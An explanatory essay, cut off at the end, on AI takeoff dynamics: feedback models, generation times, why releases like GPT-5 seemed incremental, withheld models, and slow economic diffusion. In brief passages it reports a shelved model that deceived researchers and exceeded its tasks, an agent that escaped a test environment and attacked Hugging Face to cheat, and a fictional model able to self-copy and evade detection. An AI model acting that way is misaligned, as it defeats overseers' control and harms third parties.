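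Progress doesn't have to be hyperbolic to be fast, either. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips provide about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on them grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective compute roughly tenfold a year, so it already doubles in less than four months. If capability rose in proportion to effective compute, it would grow a thousandfold every three years on a steady exponential. But if each equal gain in capability required ten times as much effective compute, the same inputs would produce linear progress.

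### Faster than exponential, with no vertical line

In the equation with Aᵖ, growth is either exponential or slower, or else it heads for a vertical line. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, showed in August 2026 that this is a peculiarity of the equation. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* he considers the alternative

rate of improvement = k × A × log A

The base-2 logarithm of A is the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to A, so it is 3 for A = 8 and 10 for A = 1,024. The growth rate therefore rises with the number of doublings so far, much more slowly than it would if it rose with A itself.

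Suppose that A starts at 2 and again takes five years to double. The next doubling takes 2.9 years, the one after that 2.1 and the next 1.6. The times shrink more and more slowly, and their total has no limit, just as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ and so on eventually passes any number. Capability is therefore finite on every date. Growth is still very fast. Ten doublings take about seventeen years on this curve, compared with just under ten on the hyperbola and fifty on the exponential, and a thousand doublings take about fifty years.

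Ord gives a general test for whether there is a vertical line. The time needed for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by the rate of improvement at that point. The line exists if and only if the times for all the gains from the starting level to infinity add up to a finite total. The total is finite when the rate is A² or even A¹·⁰¹, but infinite when it is A log A.

The intermediate kind of growth could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose slightly as that number grew, in proportion to its logarithm. Ord acknowledges that this requires precise conditions, since a little duplicated work could prevent it. Intermediate growth would be an unusual case if improvement were continuous, but he thinks it becomes the normal case once one accounts for the time each round of improvement takes.

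### Why each round has to get shorter

All the equations so far treat improvement as continuous. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test a better system before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this to a microphone picking up sound from the loudspeaker it feeds. If the two are thirty metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the howl rises in steps of that length. People don't usually notice such short steps, but in AI development the length of one round, which Ord calls the generation time, can be months or years.

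Growth is very different when gains arrive in steps rather than continuously. If A starts at 1 and improves continuously at a rate of A² per year, it becomes infinite after exactly one year. If the gains instead arrive once a year, and each adds A² to A, then A is only 2 after one year. It then goes to 6, to 42, to 1,806, and after five years to about 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite at any given date, because it has gone through a finite number of rounds and each has added a finite amount. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* makes the same observation outside AI, that the singularity disappears when a model moves in steps.

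A vertical line therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, which is possible only if the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers whose work doubles the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the faster researchers need one year for the second, six months for the third, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if the second round took half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the total time would grow without limit and progress would never reach a vertical line.

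The size of each round's gain matters surprisingly little to this result. If the rounds shorten fast enough, capability grows without limit in a finite time even when every round adds the same fixed amount. Larger gains can't make up for rounds that don't shorten fast enough.

Ord thinks the generation time is very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades. Finding a better way to do pretraining, the longest stage of a model's training, takes months. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions, in seconds. But this changes only a small part of the system, and the improvements would probably run out if everything else stayed the same.

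So he expects the growth rate to climb while AI takes over the research and the rounds get shorter, then to level off once they can't get shorter. Suppose every round doubles capability, the first takes twelve months, and each later round is 10 percent shorter than the one before. If rounds could keep getting shorter forever, the curve would go vertical after ten years. If no round can take less than a month, the first 24 rounds take a little over nine years. After that, capability doubles every month, which is only exponential growth, at about 4,000-fold a year, until the AI approaches some ceiling and the curve flattens.

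So ruling out a vertical line does very little to rule out a fast takeoff. Ord himself warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up, which leaves the curve's shape unchanged, would pack ten years of progress into each year and bring many of the same dangers.

### What the data can and can't settle

Suppose some measure of AI capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. Anyone relying on the equation with Aᵖ would conclude that growth was hyperbolic. Ord shows that if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would grow faster than any exponential, but its curve would never become vertical. Rising growth rates therefore don't show where the acceleration will end.

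Whether growth reaches a vertical line depends on the whole future course of the feedback, but measurements cover only a short stretch of it. Returns that are weak now could become strong later, or the reverse. Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as limited evidence against. Small measurement errors also matter a great deal when the exponent is close to 1. If the exponent p were measured at 1.0, give or take 0.1, and capability were now doubling every year, the data would allow a vertical line in fifteen years or none at all. So he suggests watching how fast generation times are falling and how much further they could fall, and perhaps requiring the leading companies to report them.

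How fast progress looks also depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the Elo scale, but Elo is a logarithmic measure of playing strength, so their odds of beating a given opponent have grown exponentially. A vertical line would stay vertical under this particular change of scale, because when a number goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.

Other changes of scale can make a vertical line disappear. Ord's example is a measure similar to METR's time horizon. If a model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, however long they were, its time horizon would become infinite, but its success rate would only rise to 100 percent. The model might still be poor at everything the test left out, so a curve that rises very steeply on a narrow measure is weaker evidence of a takeoff than it looks.

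### Davidson's forecast of 2023, and what came later

Tom Davidson made the older forecast that counted from 20 to 100 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks, and so started well before AI matches human experts. In 2023, when he was at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he gave about a 15 percent chance that this stretch would take less than a year and a 60 percent chance that it would take less than five, even if progress stayed continuous throughout.

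The forecast depended on how large the gap was and how fast AI would cross it. Davidson's best guess was that the more capable AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train. He expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during the takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. At fivefold a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes nearly six years, and at a hundredfold it takes two. A takeoff of less than a year would need either a smaller gap or faster growth.

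Davidson had some reasons to think the gap might be smaller. A human brain has about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's, and making an AI model three times larger, with training data to match, takes only about ten times the compute. The tasks within a job also depend on one another, so AI that can take over a fifth of them may not be much easier to build than AI that can do the whole job. As for speed, algorithms and chips were already improving quickly, and spending would probably rise. He guessed that AI would be speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 by the start of the period. In his simulations, this help and its later growth shortened the takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

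He also took the opposite case seriously, and put the chance of more than five years at 40 percent. Machines may have taken over more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most people worked on farms, but the methods involved were far from able to do the rest. AI might likewise use its speed and memory to do a fifth of today's work and still be far from doing all of it. This argument seems stronger than the comparison with chimpanzees, which treats intelligence as a single quantity even though AI's abilities are uneven.

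Davidson's best guess was that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take less than a year. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so the chips used for training can then run a huge number of copies. He estimated that OpenAI could run GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, on some 300,000 tasks at once. A model two generations later might run on tens of millions, and if it were as good as an average OpenAI researcher, the company's research staff would in effect have grown 100,000-fold. Davidson agreed with Scott Alexander that progress had been continuous and fairly predictable, and he didn't expect that to change. He expected the last stretch to be fast because so many more researchers would be working on it.

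Davidson's numbers reflect when he made them. He thought that the AI of early 2023 could not readily automate even 1 percent of tasks, and his central estimate of the computation needed for human-level AI was very high. He noted that an estimate 100,000 times lower would raise his overall probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, including scenarios where AI capability jumps, from about 25 to 40 percent.

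His later work examines the strength of the feedback rather than the length of the gap. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include feedback between different fields of research and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. If the curve resembles the hyperbola in the table, most of the growth would come near the end of those six years, so the takeoff itself could be much shorter.

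Ord explains how the exponent p arises in a simpler model of this type, where AI does all the research and A is its efficiency. More efficient AI lets the same chips run more researchers. Doubling their number speeds up progress by less than a factor of two because some of them duplicate each other's work, and a parameter λ, at most 1, measures how much of the benefit remains. Another parameter, β, measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. The exponent is p = 1 + λ − β, so growth is hyperbolic whenever λ is greater than β. Whether λ is greater than β in real AI research is an empirical question. Ord adds that a model like this describes a growing workforce of constant intelligence, so it may understate what happens if the researchers also become smarter.

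Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, doubts that adding researchers can keep helping indefinitely. Standard models assume that each doubling of their number speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. AI researchers would face similar limits. Some computations have to wait for the results of others, and a million researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work.

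The result depends on how fast the tools for dividing and coordinating research improve. If they keep up with the number of AI researchers, the standard forecast of an explosion still holds. If they fall somewhat behind, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Hardly anyone has studied which of these is likely. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and finding the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. Researchers could then improve the agents' coordination tools and see how far that point moves.

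## Would users experience a fast takeoff as a run of ordinary product updates?

Growth curves describe the best AI in existence, but most people use only the models that companies choose to release. If a takeoff lasted for years, it could well feel like a run of ordinary updates, because each release would bring a small part of the gain. A takeoff of a few months would include too few releases to make a run, and one that lasted a week would probably be over before any release.

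### Why GPT-5 seemed like a small step

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4, and many reviewers were disappointed. *New Scientist* wrote of "modest gains", and the *New Yorker* asked whether AI might not get much better than this. The computer scientist David Bader, interviewed in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), thought improvements were slowing down.

Epoch AI found that the time horizon, the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both gains fit the long-term trend. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an essay published the same month in the newsletter Obsolete, puts the time horizon at nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and seventeen minutes for GPT-5.

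The second step was smaller, but it took five months less. The first step was 36-fold growth in 34 months, or a doubling every 6.6 months, and the second was 25-fold growth in 29 months, or a doubling every 6.2 months. By this measure, progress was slightly faster during the second step, even though people found it disappointing.

Other tests give different answers, and Epoch AI warns that any choice of benchmarks for such a comparison is partly subjective. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44 percent and GPT-4 scored 86 percent, so even a perfect score would have been a smaller gain for GPT-5. On SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real programming problems, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8 percent and GPT-5 solved 65 percent.

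GPT-5 seemed like a small advance mainly because so many other models had come out since GPT-4. People compared GPT-4 with much older technology, but they compared GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old and with OpenAI's own recent models. Peter Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, mentions a rumour that OpenAI had considered giving the name to three earlier models, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3. If OpenAI had kept its intermediate models to itself, the same GPT-5 would have looked like a leap. When a 25-fold gain is split equally among ten releases, each release improves on the last by only 38 percent.

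For this reason, the Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI releases GPT-5* argued that nobody should have expected a dramatic improvement over the other models of that summer. Wildeford agreed that GPT-5 was an incremental step that did not impress experts, but called it "a giant leap for normal people". This is probably because people who had not tried the intermediate models saw several steps of progress in one day. How large an update feels therefore depends on how closely someone followed the earlier ones.

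The disappointment also affected policy debates. Two days after the release, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* later found that the best score on its capabilities index had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that. Much of the public had concluded that AI progress was slowing down when, by this measure, it was speeding up.

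### What a release policy can control

Releasing models in small steps is partly a deliberate policy. OpenAI calls it iterative deployment and intends it to give people and governments time to get used to each model and respond to it before a stronger one arrives. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning from Altman's public statements. Altman has written that many at OpenAI think the safest combination is for AGI to come soon and for the takeoff after it to be slow. If AGI came later, companies might have a large stock of unused computing power, which could make the takeoff faster. A slow takeoff would leave more time for safety research and for society to adapt.

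The post also argues against withholding models. If one company holds a model back, a rival will probably release something similar later. The public then gets a larger gain at once, with less experience of the steps leading up to it.

A commenter on the post objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. This is right, but a company can choose how its progress reaches the public. If its internal models became a hundred times more capable in a month, and it released a model every week instead of once at the end, users would see four improvements of about threefold each. That is easier to follow than a single hundredfold improvement, but everyone would still have only a month to respond.

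Obsolete argues that the policy may not even work as a warning. ChatGPT and GPT-4, released within months of each other, did much to alert the world to AI. Since then, according to the essay, the press and public have dismissed each small improvement because those two releases still set their expectations.

Companies can make a similar mistake when they judge safety one step at a time. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify, it tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. It concluded that gpt-oss might be marginally more capable in biology than existing open models. Obsolete points out that a long enough series of marginal increases could end with a model that guides someone through every step of starting a pandemic. Ten successive increases of 10 percent, for example, multiply the starting level by 2.6.

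### When the answers already seem good enough

Even a large gain in capability can be hard to notice in ordinary use. For example, models soon become so good at making an email more polite that the user can't see any improvement when a more capable model does it.

Anthropic's Fable models show how uneven the visible change can be. Fable 5.2 followed Fable 5.1 in late 2026, and the numbering suggests a minor update. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, a test of remote work, up from 17.9 for Fable 5.1. On a set of simulated robot tasks, it scored 64.9 percent, up from 27.6. But on AA-Briefcase, a test of office-style knowledge work, the score rose only from 61.5 to 66.1.

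AA-Briefcase also gives an Elo rating, on which Fable 5.2 leads Fable 5.1 by 116 points. With that lead, the newer model's work wins only about two comparisons in three. Fable 5.2 rates slightly below Anthropic's Opus 5.5, although it beats Opus 5.5 on every other test where Anthropic compared the two directly. Someone who mostly used the models to write reports might reasonably have thought that little had changed, while someone who gave them whole projects would have seen many more succeed.

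Expert users can notice gains more easily because they can test a new model on problems that the last one failed to solve. Obsolete argues that the largest gains in the year before GPT-5 were in mathematics and programming, where most people can't tell a good answer from an excellent one. A commenter on the essay felt smarter than GPT-4, was unsure about o3 and could not keep up with GPT-5. The commenter asked how anyone could tell if a model already smarter than them became twice as smart.

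People can judge a model's results without following its reasoning. They can see whether a program runs or a treatment works. But a treatment may take months to show an effect, and by then the model's developer may have released several newer ones.

Users can also overestimate how much AI helps them. Obsolete cites a METR experiment suggesting that AI tools can slow programmers down while making them feel faster. So how much a model seems to help is poor evidence of how much it actually helps, or of how fast AI is improving.

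People also get used to what they have. Altman wrote in 2025 that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", and predicted that people's expectations would rise as quickly as AI's capabilities. The reaction to GPT-5 suggests that expectations can rise even faster. But people might not adjust this way to a release a hundred times better than the last, because they need at least enough time to use something before they get used to it.

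### Models that users got late, or never

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not put on general sale. The company reported a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks, and gave this large increase in capability as its reason for restricting access. Opus 4.6 was only two months old, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

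Mythos Preview went to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which software companies, security researchers and others look for flaws in important software. By then, according to Anthropic's page on the project, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws. The programmer Simon Willison, who was not a member, thought the risks were credible and that giving security teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

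Anyone could read Anthropic's account of the model, but people who used Claude without following AI news would have noticed nothing until 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that this was the first time the general public could use a model of that class. The cloud company AWS (2026) described Mythos 5, which only a small group of customers could use, as the same model as Fable 5 without the safety classifiers that block dangerous uses.

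The public therefore got most of the leap about two months late, as a normal product launch. In later versions, the filters hardly affect performance outside the risky fields. On one test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and the restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. Most users still can't see the models' full ability in cybersecurity and biology, where a sudden gain could also affect people who never use AI.

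Governments can also delay access. In 2026 Mythos 5 became unavailable, and Anthropic restored it to some American organisations only after the US government approved.

OpenAI made similar choices a few months later. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in an upcoming model called Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Deepa Seetharaman reported on 1 September that Astra was significantly more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model at the time.

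Two days later OpenAI began to release it as GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first, paying subscribers were to follow within days, and OpenAI reserved the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers. A ChatGPT subscriber would have seen a new name in a menu about a month after OpenAI's first public warning.

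People had expected the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to be a major improvement, above all at working without human help, but it did not reach users. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but dropped it after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks.

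In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. The only sign of the missing model in the product itself was a skipped version number. When a company cancels a release, users get whatever progress it contained later, as part of a larger step, or not at all.

These delays were short by the standards of most industries, but they would matter much more if AI were improving faster. A two-month delay would cover a sixth of a year-long takeoff and two-thirds of a three-month one. Finding out how far internal models are ahead of public ones, and whether the gap is growing, would take measurements from inside the companies.

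### Ten doublings, delivered every two months

Suppose that a takeoff consists of ten doublings of capability, about a thousandfold in total, and that a company releases its latest model every two months. If capability doubles at a steady pace, the length of the takeoff determines what users see:

| Length of takeoff | Releases during it | Doublings per release | Each model compared with the last |
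|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 18 | 0.56 | 1.5 times as capable |
| 1 year | 6 | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| 3 months | 1 or 2 | up to 6.7 | up to 100 times |
| 1 week | usually none | 10, once it is over | 1,000 times |

A three-year takeoff would feel familiar to users. Measured in doublings of the time horizon, capability grew by about a third of a doubling every two months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But METR found a shorter doubling time of four months from 2024 onwards, or half a doubling every two months. Compared with that pace, a three-year takeoff would bring updates hardly larger than the ones people were already getting in 2025, and these could add up to superintelligence without any one of them standing out.

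In the one-year case, every release would improve on the last by more than users had ever seen over the same interval. People who relied on AI for difficult work would surely notice, though those who wanted help with emails might not. A three-month takeoff would include one or two releases at most, which is too few to call a run of updates. In the one-week case, there is only about a one-in-eight chance that a scheduled release would fall within the week.

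All this assumes a steady pace. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as on the hyperbola with p equal to 2, a one-year takeoff looks quite different. The releases still come every two months:

| Month | Capability, compared with the start | Gain over the last release |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 times |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.25 times |
| 6 | 2 | 1.33 times |
| 8 | 3 | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 6 | 2 times |
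| 12 | about 1,000 | about 170 times |

The first four updates are no larger than those in the steady three-year takeoff, and even the fifth only doubles capability. The sixth is larger than all the others put together, so a user who based their expectations on the first five would badly underestimate it.

Testing widens the gap between users and insiders. If the company spent two months checking each model before release, users at the end of the year would have the model from month 10. That model would be six times as capable as the best model at the start of the takeoff, while the company's internal model would be a thousand times as capable. Over the whole takeoff, the public would have seen only five fairly ordinary improvements.

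The gap between releases may not stay at two months. AI could do more of the testing, and competition could push companies to release faster. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna within one month. But a company whose AI was speeding up its research might delay releases to save computing power for that research and to keep rivals from learning how far it had got. Obsolete predicts that a company that automates AI research will have a strong incentive to keep its discovery quiet.

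### What the public sees in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a fictional month-by-month account of OpenBrain, an American company that uses AI to speed up its own research. The scenario measures this speed-up by how much faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms than it would without AI.

| Date in the scenario | Speed-up inside OpenBrain | OpenBrain's newest public model |
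|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 times | Agent-1 |
| Late 2026 | about 2 times | Agent-1-mini |
| January 2027 | 3 times | Agent-1-mini |
| March 2027 | 4 times | Agent-1-mini |
| June 2027 | 10 times | Agent-1-mini |
| August 2027 | 25 times | Agent-3-mini |
| September 2027 | 50 times | Agent-3-mini |

OpenBrain finds in January 2027 that its new model, Agent-2, might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and evade detection. The company decides not to release the model, partly for this reason and partly to concentrate on research. Only about 200 employees, 50 government officials and a number of foreign spies know what Agent-2 can do. In May, most academics, journalists and politicians still underestimate how fast AI is improving, in part because few have access to the newest models.

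The public catches up in July, and only because competing American companies release models close to what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releasing Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of its best internal model. It is still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. Nobody in the story takes this for an ordinary update. Investors rush in and companies almost stop hiring new programmers, but sceptics keep pointing to things the model can't do. Everyone can tell something big is happening, "but no one agrees on what it is".

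The scenario describes no further public model during the next two months, so a customer using Agent-3-mini would see none of the progress OpenBrain makes in that time. If algorithmic progress ran at 25 times the old pace in August and 50 times in September, OpenBrain would make about six years' worth of it. Overall progress would be about three years' worth, because algorithms account for only half of it and the supply of chips grows no faster than before.

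AI 2027 probably understates how often the public would see new models, because it leaves out OpenBrain's minor releases to keep the story short. It gives 2027 as the most likely year for AI to become a superhuman coder, but its median estimates range from 2028 to 2030, and it allows that events could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both withheld models because of the models' hacking abilities, much as OpenBrain does with Agent-2. But they announced what the models could do, and most users got a version within weeks or months. OpenAI also spoke of an "AGI era" alongside a staged product launch, about ten months before OpenBrain does. Competition seems to have kept the public closer to the frontier than it is in the scenario. That could change if one company pulled far enough ahead to stop worrying about its rivals' products.

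### Events that did seem sudden

The strongest reason to doubt that a takeoff would pass as a run of updates is that AI has already surprised the public several times, most obviously with ChatGPT in late 2022. But Obsolete explains that this surprise owed little to any recent jump in capability. OpenAI had released InstructGPT, an earlier model that could follow instructions, in January of that year, and it already had the much stronger GPT-4, which it had not yet released. ChatGPT was new in letting anyone talk to such a model. Public surprise can therefore come long after the advance that made it possible.

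Other surprises have not come from products. In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and got onto the internet. It then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on the test, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Some people called it a marketing stunt, while others panicked. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, pointed out that the models were still pursuing a task people had given them and that OpenAI was able to shut them down.

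According to Seetharaman, OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks. Users learned about the attack from the news. They would not have noticed the ability behind it or the pause from using ChatGPT.

Cyberattacks that autumn affected many more people. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to the news site CyberScoop. According to Nippon.com, Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring. AI probably played a part in many of these breaches.

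According to the British agency, the attackers used familiar methods, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently. Many used cheap open models or illegally resold access, so they did not need the newest systems. As attacks gradually become cheaper and easier, their number can rise suddenly once enough people find them worth attempting. Someone whose personal data leaked that October would have experienced a sudden change in what AI could do to them, even if their own chatbot had not changed in weeks.

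## Would the economy and daily life change as fast as the AI?

A hacker can use a new model on the day it becomes available. A hospital has to find a product that uses the model, test it on its own patients, train its staff and get legal approval. Most of the economy is more like the hospital, so it would change later than the AI does. Some researchers expect this delay to last decades. Others think the most important events could happen during the delay, while output and employment still looked normal.

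### From a better model to a different economy

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, makes the best-known case for a long delay. They call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades.

*Lab vs. Life*, an account of the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, describes four stages by which AI changes the economy and daily life. Researchers invent a better model, companies turn it into products, people and firms start using them, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt. Narayanan, in slides of the same title as the essay, gives programming as an example. Language models came first, then code editors with built-in AI, then individuals making simple apps for themselves. Speeding up the first stage does not automatically speed up the others.

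Even the step from model to product can take a while. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to the essay, hardly anyone used OpenAI's "thinking" models for almost a year after their release. Use rose sharply only when GPT-5 began to choose the right model automatically. People also adopt a technology long before they rely on it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

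Reorganising work usually takes longer still. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned whole factories around many small motors. Other changes need many organisations to agree. The follow-up gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

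Where mistakes are dangerous, the speed of adoption depends on testing. The hospital software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. *Lab vs. Life* compares AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have been in development for about twenty years. AlphaZero could play millions of games inside a computer, but Waymo has to learn from real roads. By November 2026, its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, *Fortune* reported, yet California had just barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure.

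Some steps also take a minimum amount of time that depends little on intelligence. A drug trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse, and a chip factory takes years to build. Kapoor and Narayanan add that societies will not, and should not, let AI developers run experiments on people as fast as the developers would like.

### Would better AI shorten the delay?

Kapoor and Narayanan's follow-up explains that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their argument. They do not expect AI progress to stall, but they doubt that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because an AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design.

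They go further and predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at some important tasks, such as forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how well anyone can do these things, and that people are already close to the limit. Someone could reject this claim, expect a fast capability takeoff and still believe that the impact takeoff will be slow, because the argument about delay is separate.

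*Lab vs. Life* raises two objections. Businesses had to reorganise around earlier technologies, but a sufficiently flexible AI might adapt to the business. And a few start-ups or lightly regulated countries could adopt AI quickly and then outcompete everyone else, much as Uber ignored taxi laws. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually, but only "at first".

The history of electricity and computers gives good reason to expect some delay before better AI changes the economy and daily life. It is weaker evidence about how long the delay would last once AI could do most of the work of adapting, because electric motors could not redesign factories or train workers. Better AI would probably shorten the stages that are mainly office work, but it would do less to speed up trials, construction and political agreement. The delay should be shortest at AI companies,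 which can use a new model without finding a customer or waiting for a regulator.

### More code, but not much more software

Software is a good place to look for the delay, since programmers adopted AI early and few need a regulator's approval. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports that tools that suggest code as the developer types raised coding activity by 40 percent. Adding agents that write code alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. But developers completed only 30 percent more releases.

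That comparison slightly exaggerates the gap. The researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for the agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly. A fairer comparison is probably between 140 percent more coding and 30 percent more releases, which is still a large difference. The number of new apps in popular app stores also rose, but downloads did not rise to match.

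The researchers blame the steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes, testing and deciding what users want. Suppose, for example, that writing code is 40 percent of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.4 times as fast. Each release then takes 77 percent as long, which allows 30 percent more releases. Even if AI wrote code instantly, releases would rise by only two-thirds, because the other 60 percent of the work would take as long as before.

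The same problem can affect a whole economy. In the model in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), productivity depends especially on tasks that few people do and that delay everyone else.

Researchers disagree about whether AI will remove these bottlenecks. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide knowledge work into deciding, executing and delivering. AI compresses the executing stage, but they argue that greater capability alone won't compress the other two. Demirer thinks AI can take over many of the later steps, except where they depend on technical or institutional knowledge.

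If Demirer is right, steady progress in what AI can do could have modest effects for years and then, abruptly, very large ones. If AI does half of a job a hundred times as fast as people do, total output only doubles. Output rises about ninefold when AI does 90 percent of the job, about fiftyfold at 99 percent and a hundredfold at 100 percent, so most of the gain comes from automating the last tenth. But if the last tenth is something AI can't speed up, such as waiting for a trial to finish, output never rises more than tenfold.

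### Jobs and productivity in 2026

The effect on employment is visible in some places but small overall. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (about 4.5 percent) fewer than if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

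Most of the missing workers are people employers never hired, rather than people who lost their jobs. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed across the wider economy.

AI may not be the main cause of the decline. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The decline began in April 2023, only a month after GPT-4 came out, and few employers could have reorganised around it by then, which suggests that something else started the decline. AI is a more plausible cause of the later losses, especially among beginners.

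Other evidence is similarly mixed. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* concludes that AI has probably had little effect on total employment, though it may partly explain why new graduates struggle to find work. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* reported in June 2026 that the most threatened jobs made up a small share of the total, but that sectors which normally add jobs were losing them. Imas' *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* at first found gains in studies of individual tasks but not in national statistics. After a large upward revision to the American figures, Imas concluded in March 2026 that they were beginning to show the effect of AI.

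Someone with a secure job could have noticed little of this, while a new graduate looking for office work probably would have noticed but might not have known whether to blame AI, interest rates or bad luck.

### Revenue is growing much faster

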